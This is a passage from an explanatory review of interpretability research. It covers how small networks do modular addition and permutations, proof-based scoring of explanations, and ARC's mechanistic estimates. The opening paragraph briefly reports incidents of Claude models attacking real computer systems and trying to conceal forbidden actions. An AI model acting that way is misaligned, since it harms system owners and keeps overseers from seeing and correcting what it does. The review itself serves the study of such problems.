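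Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team changed its focus partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning will miss more. The team is also investigating incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems or tried to conceal forbidden actions. Lindsey still wants these investigations to produce explanations that the public can follow, and a direction that changes a model's behaviour when subtracted will not provide one by itself.

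## Small networks that learned modular addition

The explanation that researchers most often cite as both checkable and intelligible is of a network with no practical use. The network adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 5, 3 + 4 gives 2. People do the same calculation when they work out times on a 12-hour clock. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1 because the hours start again after 12.

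Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on this task with a modulus of 113. An attention layer gathers information from the two input numbers, and a layer of 512 neurons processes the result. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. They represented the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to show that 5 comes after 4. The network still learned to answer almost all the questions it had never seen, and Nanda and colleagues worked out how from its weights and activations.

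### Addition by angles

The network places the numbers around a circle. With modulus $p$, the number $n$ goes at the angle $2\pi kn/p$, where the frequency $k$ is how many times the numbers wind around the circle. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles.

With $p = 5$ and $k = 1$, neighbouring numbers are 72° apart, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. These angles add up to 504°, which is a full turn plus 144°, the position of 2.

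The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of the point on the circle. Writing $w$ for $2\pi k/p$, it combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

For 3 and 4, the cosine is $(-0.81)(0.31) - (-0.59)(-0.95) = -0.81$ and the sine is $(-0.59)(0.31) + (-0.81)(-0.95) = 0.59$. These are the coordinates of the point at 144°.

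The network then gives every possible answer $c$ a score:

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc$$

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score.

| Answer $c$ | Angle, 72° × (7 − $c$) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 504° | −0.81 |
| 1 | 432° | 0.31 |
| 2 | 360° | 1.00 |
| 3 | 288° | 0.31 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 |

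This works less well with 113 numbers. With $k = 1$, adjacent numbers are only about 3° apart, so the right answer scores 1 and each neighbour scores $\cos(2\pi/113) \approx 0.9985$. A lead of 0.0015 is enough in exact arithmetic, but a small error in the weights could reverse it. Very large weights could magnify the lead, but the training procedure penalised them.

The network adds up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Because 113 is prime, each frequency places the numbers at the same 113 positions on a circle but in a different order, so a wrong answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on others. If the five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the numbers next to it score about −2. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 16 places away on either side, score about 2.6, so the right answer's lead grows from 0.0015 with one frequency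 to about 2.4 with five.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved how many frequencies are enough. If a network uses $m$ frequencies picked at random, the right answer leads every other by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

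For $p = 113$, six random frequencies give at least a 90% chance of a lead above 0.6. The number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and the number in the trained networks also grew logarithmically.

### The checks and their results

Nanda and colleagues first examined the weights. A Fourier transform breaks a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies, and an arbitrary list needs many of them. The weights that convert the input symbols into activations had only six sizeable frequencies out of a possible 56, and later parts of the network used five of those six. The weights leading from the neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of waves at the same five frequencies; the remainder was less than 0.55% of the size of the whole. Such a pattern seems unlikely to have arisen by chance, and anyone can see it by running the published code.

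The formula also fits the outputs. A weighted sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's more than 1.4 million scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple expression in a single frequency explains over 85% of the neuron's variance.

The ablations are better evidence because they change the network. Their results are reported as loss, which is close to zero when the network gives the right answer nearly all the probability and about 4.7 when it gives all 113 answers equal probability.

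| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their simple expressions | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything but the five frequencies from the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove from the neurons' output the ten directions (a cosine and a sine for each frequency) that the explanation says matter | 5.27 |

The explanation passed a stricter test than almost any other explanation of a network has. Removing the parts that should be noise if the explanation is right slightly improved the network's performance, and removing the parts that should be essential made it perform worse than random guessing.

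The explanation also helped explain "grokking", in which networks learning this task soon answer every training question correctly but fail on other questions for thousands of passes through the data, then improve abruptly. Nanda and colleagues measured two losses throughout training. They calculated the restricted loss by keeping only the five frequencies in the network's scores, and the excluded loss by removing those frequencies and testing the network on its training questions. The network memorised answers during the first 1,400 passes. The angle-adding circuit formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, although performance on new questions hardly changed. The penalty on large weights then removed the memorised answers, and performance on new questions jumped.

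*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely. It also notes that researchers usually derive the measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues needed the final five frequencies to calculate theirs, and they could not predict when the jump would come. Varma and colleagues (2023) did make a successful prediction from a related account, which explains grokking as a competition between memorising and generalising circuits. They predicted, and then observed, "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise loses the ability when it trains further on too few examples.

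The identities multiply a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$, but a neuron can only add up weighted inputs and turn negative totals into zero. Nanda and colleagues showed what went into the neurons and what came out, but not how the neurons did the multiplication. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, object that this layer had been checked only by running it on every possible input, which in their view gives no understanding of how it works.

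### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that similar networks might do the sum differently. They trained transformers with a modulus of 59. Some had ordinary attention, which can multiply quantities that depend on the inputs. In others, they fixed the attention so that it only averaged the two numbers' activations. They gave the name "Clock" to the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, and "Pizza" to a new one that they found in the networks with fixed attention.

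The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. With five numbers, the midpoint of 3 and 4 lies in the direction 252°, at a distance of 0.81 from the centre. The midpoint of 0 and 2 lies at 72°, at a distance of 0.31. Both pairs add up to 2, and their midpoints lie on opposite sides of the centre on a single straight line. Every possible sum has its own line, and the regions nearest to each line look like slices of a pizza. To find the answer, the network in effect doubles the direction, and 252° and 72° both become 144°, the position of 2. The resulting score is

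$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The second factor is the Clock's score, and the first is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so a network with only that circle couldn't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite numbers have midpoints so close to the centre that their sums are also hard to distinguish.

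Someone who understands the formula can therefore predict where a Pizza network will fail if it loses some of its circles. Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by keeping only one circle, which reduced accuracy to 32.8% overall and to zero for pairs separated by particular distances. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%. A network with ordinary attention stayed at 100% with three circles, and even with one, its errors didn't depend on the distance between the numbers.

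With all their circles in place, both kinds of network answer every question correctly, but their scores differ. For the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explains about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula explains about 75%. A researcher who had considered only the Clock might have found 75% encouraging and attributed the rest to noise.

The strength of attention and the width of the network determined which pattern appeared, and some networks seemed to combine the two. Most networks in this experiment fitted neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, met the strict threshold that Zhong and colleagues set for a circular arrangement of the numbers. In the others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

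Yip and colleagues then explained how the neurons in a Pizza network double the direction. All the neurons that share a frequency compute the same wave, each shifted by its own amount $\phi$. The weights from each neuron to the scores follow a wave shifted by almost exactly twice that amount. Adding up the neurons' contributions approximates the area under a curve by thin rectangles, one per neuron, and the exact area is the required score:

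$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c)$$

ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Yip and colleagues found the same structure in another 150 transformers and could bound the error of the approximation from the weights without running every input. Their explanation is more complete than the earlier ones, but it requires readers to be comfortable with integrals as well as cosines.

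### Whether the two algorithms are different

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues challenged the distinction between Clock and Pizza networks in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded one network of each type that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the totals inside the neurons before the step that removes negative numbers. In both networks, these totals formed the same flat disc of midpoints, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. Across 703 trained networks, they found the two types almost indistinguishable by this measure. They conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, "does not occur naturally in practice".

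They prove part of their argument as a theorem, assuming that each neuron's total is the sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$ with the same frequency. If the two waves have the same shift, the totals for all pairs of numbers form the disc. If the shifts are independent, the totals form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. They found this shape in networks that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together. Under these assumptions, the Clock's circle cannot appear at that stage.

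This leaves most of the account by Nanda and colleagues intact. Their claim that the attention layer and the neurons together add the angles still holds, as do the circles, the handful of frequencies and the cosine scores. The more specific picture, in which attention has already added the angles before the neurons do anything, does not. The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the scores also remain, so the teams partly disagree about how much two mechanisms must differ to count as two algorithms.

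McCracken and colleagues go further and describe all these networks by one abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, a number's remainders on division by 7 and by 13 determine its remainder on division by 91. If the first two remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the third must be 10, because no other number from 0 to 90 fits. A prime modulus can't be split into smaller factors like this, so the networks use an approximate version, in which each frequency picks out a set of likely answers and only the right answer belongs to every set. On this view, Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm.

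The abstract description covers more networks but gives less detail about each. Someone who knew only this description could not predict that a Pizza network does worse on nearly opposite numbers. Whether that matters depends on what they want to predict.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) supports the part everyone agrees on. It analyses mathematically how each neuron comes to specialise in a single frequency during training, and how the neurons' shifts align.

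A large language model may not do such sums in the same way. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a study by Feucht and colleagues of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model reuses a mechanism for ordinary base-10 addition rather than a special circuit for the twelve months. It does the same for weekdays and hours. A researcher who had studied only the small networks might well have looked for a circular representation of the twelve months.

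### Two explanations of networks that combine permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is roughly a collection of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects (permutations) form another group, in which combining two operations means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks learn the same general algorithm for every such group.

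Their algorithm uses representations. A representation assigns a matrix, or grid of numbers, to each operation, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two operations. If $\rho(a)$ is the matrix for operation $a$, the network's score for answer $c$ is

$$\mathrm{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest when the inverse matrix $\rho(c)^{-1}$ exactly undoes what $a$ and $b$ did together. That happens when $c$ is the combination of $a$ and $b$, so the right answer wins. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, so the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found becomes a special case.

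The evidence was of the same kind as before. In a network that combined permutations of five objects, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Chughtai and colleagues could recover the combined operation's matrices almost exactly from the neurons' activations. When they removed the part of the activations that corresponded to these matrices for the main representation, the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55.

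Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that most neurons' inputs took only a few distinct values, each corresponding to a coset. A coset here is a set of permutations that share a property, such as moving the object in place 5 to place 2.

One of their examples is a neuron that helps determine whether two permutations together move the object in place 5 to place 1. The first permutation moves that object to place $m$, and the second moves whatever is in place $n$ to place 1, so together they move the object from 5 to 1 exactly when $m = n$. The first permutation contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the neuron's total as $m$ goes from 1 to 5, and the second contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 as $n$ does. The contributions cancel only when $m = n$. If $m = 4$ and $n = 2$, the total is 2 + 2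 = 4, the neuron becomes active, and the network can rule out every answer that moves the object from 5 to 1. The neuron turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect mismatches where $m$ is less than $n$. With neurons for all 25 pairs of places, it can identify the combined permutation.

Readers can follow this explanation without knowing matrix algebra, and it also passed its tests. Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that didn't fit the coset pattern from 128 networks, and accuracy stayed the same in 126 of them. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contributions destroyed the cancellation and reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both signs preserved it and left accuracy at 100%. When they replaced the neurons' usual function with the absolute value, so that a single neuron could detect both kinds of mismatch, the loss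 fell to almost zero, although nobody had trained the network to work that way.

They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They argued that most of Chughtai and colleagues' other evidence fits cosets equally well. Quantities that are constant on cosets are combinations of entries from a small number of representations, so removing those representations also removes the coset information, and performance collapses whichever explanation is right. The scores look similar too, because the number of cosets that two permutations share rises and falls with the trace. The tests had shown that this information mattered but not how the network used it, just as ablating unit 87 cannot show whether the unit responds to fingers or to skin.

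### Comparing the explanations by proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons worked together. In the networks that Wu and colleagues trained, each neuron belonged to a single representation and was also constant on cosets.

The missing part of the explanation was a set of points that the representation's matrices only rearrange. For permutations of four objects, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron, since any rotation or reflection that preserves the tetrahedron rearranges its corners. For five objects, they can be five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Each neuron uses a pair of points, and a complete circuit has neurons for every pair. All the permutations that move a given point to the same position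 produce the same value, which is why Stander and colleagues saw cosets.

This explanation also solved a puzzle reported by Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The common one needs at least 5 points, and therefore a circuit of 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs at least 10 points and therefore 100 neurons.

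To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues tried to turn them into proofs that a network reaches a certain accuracy. For each explanation, they wrote a program that builds an idealised network and calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Where the explanation doesn't specify something, the calculation uses the worst case. If the right answer's lead in the idealised network is larger than the greatest possible difference, the real network must also give the right answer. They ran the programs on 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects.

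| Basis of the guarantee | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |
| Sets of points, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Sets of points, the 55% of networks that fit the explanation on inspection | 91.7% | not reported separately |

Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing because many different weights would make the right contributions cancel, and some of them would produce a bad network. Chughtai and colleagues said that the neurons multiply matrices but did not explain how.

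A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset explanation, whose observations about neurons were true. Turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues accept that their program may have given a lower guarantee than necessary. A high guarantee, however, is strong evidence that the explanation captures something real. Passing Stander and colleagues' intervention tests turned out to be weaker evidence than it had seemed. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not hold, the results went in the same direction. Failing the tests would still have counted heavily against the explanation.

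The proofs also exposed gaps in Wu and colleagues' own account. For about half the networks the guarantee was close to 100%, and for most of the rest it was 0%. They found that many of the failures lacked some of the necessary pairs of points or combined them inconsistently. All these networks fitted the patterns that the earlier teams had described, so without the proofs Wu and colleagues might have believed that they understood them all, rather than the roughly half they claim to understand.

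*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) helps explain why one of those patterns is so common. It proves that, in an idealised form of training, every neuron settles on a single representation with probability one. Chughtai and colleagues' observation about individual neurons has therefore held up better than their account of what the neurons do together.

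## Small networks whose explanations are scored by proof or calculation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried turning explanations of networks into proofs on an easier task than the permutations Wu and colleagues later used. Each network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and picks the largest. There are $64^4$ possible lists, about 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points, and the average network answered 99.92% of lists correctly.

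Each network is a transformer with a single attention layer and no neurons after it. The layer divides its attention among the four numbers almost entirely according to their size. Raising a number by 1 makes its attention about 3.4 times as large relative to the others. In the list 50, 12, 49, 31, the 50 gets about 77% of the attention, the 49 gets about 23%, and the other two get almost nothing. The layer then raises each number's score in proportion to the attention it received, so 50 gets the highest score.

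Almost anyone can follow this explanation, and it passed an ordinary ablation test. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention that depends on the order of the list, average accuracy hardly changed. They then asked how much of the 99.92% accuracy the explanation could guarantee.

### How an explanation becomes a proof

As with the permutation networks, the guarantee is a lower limit on a particular network's accuracy. Its proof has two parts. One is a program $C$ that takes a network's weights and calculates a number. The other is a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are:

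$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy of } M, \text{ for every network } M \text{ of this design.}$$

Running the program on one network completes the proof for that network. The argument is the same for every network, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by how much arithmetic the program does.

The longest program tries every list. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no explanation of the network, but the computation grows exponentially with the length of the list, and lists of four numbers were the longest it could feasibly check.

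An explanation shortens the proof by making some cases redundant. The attention layer takes a weighted average of what the numbers in the list contribute, and an average cannot be worse than the worst contribution. The program therefore only needs to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (which has an extra effect because the network gives its answer at that position) and one other. For 50, 12, 49, 31, the program tries 50 and 31 first with 12 and then with 49. If the network picks 50 every time, it must also pick 50 for the original list. That leaves at most $64^3$, or about 262,000, combinations.

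Even shorter proofs consider only two numbers at a time and assume the worst case for everything else. Gross and colleagues call this a "pessimal ablation" because the prover replaces an activation with the most harmful possible value rather than its average.

Knowing more about the network can improve the worst case a proof must allow for. Suppose one part of a network adds −10 to the right answer's lead when the largest number is odd, another part adds 10 when it is odd, and both add 0 when it is even. The total is always 0. A prover who takes the worst value of each part separately gets −10, because this treats the largest number as odd for the first part and even for the second. A prover who knows that the second part also depends on the largest number can add the two parts together first, and gets 0. Regrouping parts this way doubled the guarantee from one of the short proofs.

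| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 99.9% | $2^{47}$ (141 trillion) | $2^{30}$ |
| Three numbers at a time | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | $2^{14}$ |
| Two numbers at a time | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | $2^{13}$ |
| Two at a time, without the regrouping | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Two at a time, with attention reduced to a single pattern | 67.5% | $2^{22}$ | $2^{12}$ |

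The second proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than trying every list, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. After the second proof, the guarantees fall quickly. Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof, and some of the most compressed gave guarantees of only about 30%.

### What the proofs leave unexplained

The last column of the table, the proof's unexplained dimensionality, is an attempt to measure understanding. It counts the values someone would still have to look up to know the network's behaviour completely, assuming the explanation is right about the network's structure. Without an explanation, they would need 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million lists, or $2^{30}$ values (about a billion). If they know how the network divides into parts, they need only a few small tables, the largest of them 64 by 64.

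Longer proofs generally left more dimensions unexplained, which supports the idea that understanding shortens proofs. But the relationship is loose, since the proof in the table's last row leaves the fewest dimensions unexplained yet takes more arithmetic than the two above it. The numbers are also less impressive given that the network has 8,320 weights. Even the best of these explanations leaves roughly half that many values to look up.

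The proofs were most useful for showing where the explanation was incomplete. Gross and colleagues could not find a way to check the copying step that took little computation, partly because they did not know how the network copies 64 different numbers through an internal space with only 32 dimensions. Trying to prove that the network "copies the number" exposed this gap, which is easy to miss in the informal description. But they say the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

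More faithful explanations gave better guarantees. Several of the short proofs treat the table of attention scores as if it contained a single pattern, in which scores rise with the size of the number. That pattern was on average about 620 times stronger than the next one, but the ratio varied between networks. Networks with a higher ratio tended to get tighter guarantees from the same proof. In the kind of proof where this trend was clearest, the ratio accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness.

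Small errors with no discernible pattern were the biggest obstacle. Suppose that an explanation ignores 10,000 contributions of size 0.01, some positive and some negative. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1.$$

A prover who cannot show that 10,000 errors of 0.01 each cancel has to allow for a total error of $0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 100$. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the errors they had to allow for were orders of magnitude larger than the actual errors, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up from layer to layer.

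As with the coset explanation, a low guarantee does not refute this one. The explanation is almost certainly right about these networks, even though the short proofs that rely on it most guarantee 70% at best.

### Estimates instead of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, concluded that proofs would not be practical for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the difficulty to the well-known problem of proving that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. Nobody has proved this, although no known pattern in the digits suggests otherwise. It is often much harder to prove that a pattern is absent than that one is present.

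ARC therefore assumes there is no pattern until someone points one out. On that assumption, the best estimate for the share of π's digits that are zero is one in ten. Unlike a proof, this estimate is open to revision. Interpretability researchers already reason like this. If one neuron detects curves and has strong connections to a later neuron, they conclude that the later neuron probably detects curves too, without first ruling out a third neuron that cancels the signal.

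ARC now calls the result a mechanistic estimate, meaning an estimate of a network's performance deduced from its weights and structure without running the network on sample inputs. Gabriel Wu made one for the networks that pick the largest number. Wu's estimate roughly followed the argument of the three-number proof but approximated the errors instead of bounding them. It came much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees did.

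ARC's *Competing with sampling* uses an extreme case to show what "deduced" means. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but running the network on a hundred of its $2^n$ possible inputs gives 1 every time. A statistician would conclude that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimator should answer $100/2^n$, because nothing in the explanation connects the hundred inputs with the rest. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short reason, which the explanation should include. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and its rough test is whether a method avoids random sampling.

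A bad estimate is easy to make. For a network that chooses among ten answers, one could guess an accuracy of 10% without looking at a single weight. ARC's first way of scoring an estimate is to compare its squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. If a network's true accuracy is $p$, running it on $N$ random inputs and counting the correct answers gives an average squared error of

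$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}.$$

When an accuracy of 95.3% is estimated from 10,000 sampled inputs, the expected squared error is about 0.0000045, so the estimate is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that uses the same amount of computation has to be at least as accurate. Anyone with the weights can make the comparison, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation.

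ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimator can always match sampling if it has a suitable explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's size. The first version of the conjecture allowed the "explanation" to consist of the answer. ARC fixed this by requiring good estimates for questions chosen at random, so an explanation that only contains the answer to one question is not enough.

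Matching sampling is already difficult, but ARC hopes to beat it by a wide margin when an event is rare. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent things go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is $10^{-18}$, and sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to detect it. Someone who knew the three conditions and that they were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total.

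### Counting surprise in bits

ARC's second score, surprise accounting, is meant to show when an explanation is complete. It is the sum, in bits, of how much one has to assume for the explanation and how surprising the behaviour remains given the explanation. A coincidence with probability $q$ counts as $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, so an even chance is 1 bit and a one-in-1,024 chance is 10 bits.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Both halves of the circuit take the same eight true-or-false inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

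| Explanation | Bits assumed | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half is also an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With the last explanation, the mystery is gone. The two halves always give opposite results, so one of them is always TRUE.

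The score does not closely match how enlightening a person would find an explanation. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates is substantial progress toward the answer, but it lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit. The final explanation takes 23 bits because the pattern has to hold at 22 places besides the last gate, while a person needs only the idea that one half is the opposite of the other. ARC also accepts a table of every answer as a good enough explanation if nothing else scores better.

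On this measure, ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that produced it. For example, picking the best of 1,024 random networks would count as 10 bits. Training is harder to measure, and the number of bits needed to store the weights gives only an upper limit.

### Ten parameters, then 32

In January 2026, ARC applied both scores to a collection of networks of 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC's *AlgZoo* focuses on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the numbers one at a time and update a few neurons after each.

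The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes has two neurons and ten parameters. It takes two numbers as input, so the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that never makes a mistake, and this version is the easiest way to see how the network works. After the network processes both numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, one neuron holds the amount by which $x_1$ exceeds $x_0$, and the other holds the amount by which $x_0$ exceeds $x_1$. A negative amount is replaced by zero. For 3 followed by 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0. The first neuron's value counts toward choosing the first position, so the network correctly chooses the 3.

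The weights of the trained network are slightly off. It chooses the second position when

$$a_0x_0 - a_1x_1 > 0,$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four regions, the network is right as long as the correct one of the two is larger. The other two regions contain the line $x_0 = x_1$, where the right answer changes, so there $a_0$ and $a_1$ have to be almost equal. They agree to within about one part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048.

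The network therefore makes mistakes only when the two numbers are nearly the same. The line along which its answer changes is tilted away from the correct line by about 1/4,096 of a radian on each side of the origin. Every direction in the plane is equally likely for the inputs ARC used, and a full circle is $2\pi$ radians, so the error rate is about

$$\frac{2 \times 1/4{,}096}{2\pi} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

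The calculated rate is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of four of them is greater or less than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which of $a_0$ and $a_1$ is larger in four of the regions
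- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each

ARC judges that 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, and so it is fairly comfortable claiming full understanding. The claim seems right, but ARC did not calculate the amount of optimisation. The hand-built network is more convincing evidence that people understand this one, because it shows they could remove its errors.

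The second network has four neurons and 32 parameters, and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. Checking every region separately would now take too many bits, so ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to treat similar regions together. Their estimates roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They think they more or less understand the network, though they are less sure of this than they were with the first. They could again build a better network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

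### The network with 432 parameters

The third network has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. Despite substantial effort, ARC does not fully understand it. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough if a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy merely matched sampling.

Some of the neurons are easy to interpret. Neurons 2 and 4 together track the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 equals the previous maximum, and neuron 4 equals the amount by which the newest number exceeds it.

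| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Record (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Neuron 7 holds the difference between the maximum so far and the newest number. Neurons 6 and 1 compute a similar difference but leave one recent number out of the maximum. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and then the new maximum is the second-largest. With 3, 7 and 5, leaving out the 3 or the 5 gives 7, and leaving out the 7 gives 5.

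ARC extended the idea into a hand-built network that calculates all ten maximums and reaches 99% accuracy. But it needs 22 neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network must do at least part of the task another way. The hand-built network therefore shows that ARC's researchers understand a good method for the task, but not that the trained network uses it. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons with neurons in its own design. Even the five readable neurons fit their descriptions only approximately, and the errors grow as the descriptions get more complex.

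Several readers worked on the problem in the comments on ARC's announcement. One described four neurons well in terms of the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the network was always right when all but the two largest numbers were set to zero, which suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the other eight. This reader also found that ablating almost any neuron badly reduced accuracy, and that the network handles a list differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. In a later account, the activations follow a spiral as the network reads the list, and the angle along the spiral gives the position of the answer.

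These descriptions are good enough for someone to predict certain neurons' behavior from them. In reply, another commenter asked whether the argument could become an estimate of the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The reader made progress by working out which neurons stay active at each step, but did not estimate the network's overall accuracy.

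ARC's standard is much stricter than the one most interpretability researchers use. By the usual standard, five readable neurons and a spiral would be enough for a respectable paper, but ARC counts the explanation as incomplete because nobody can calculate the 95.3% figure from it. This prevents researchers from explaining the tidy part of a network and assuming that the rest does not matter. A language model can easily find the second-largest of ten numbers, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should expect to understand a network like this one first.

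### Networks with random weights

ARC regards these case studies as a warm-up for methods that a computer could apply automatically. It began with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output, over random inputs, of networks with random weights and several layers of neurons.

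Their method works with distributions instead of individual inputs. Suppose that a neuron's total, before the step that turns negative numbers into zero, follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. The neuron's average activation must then be

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma,$$

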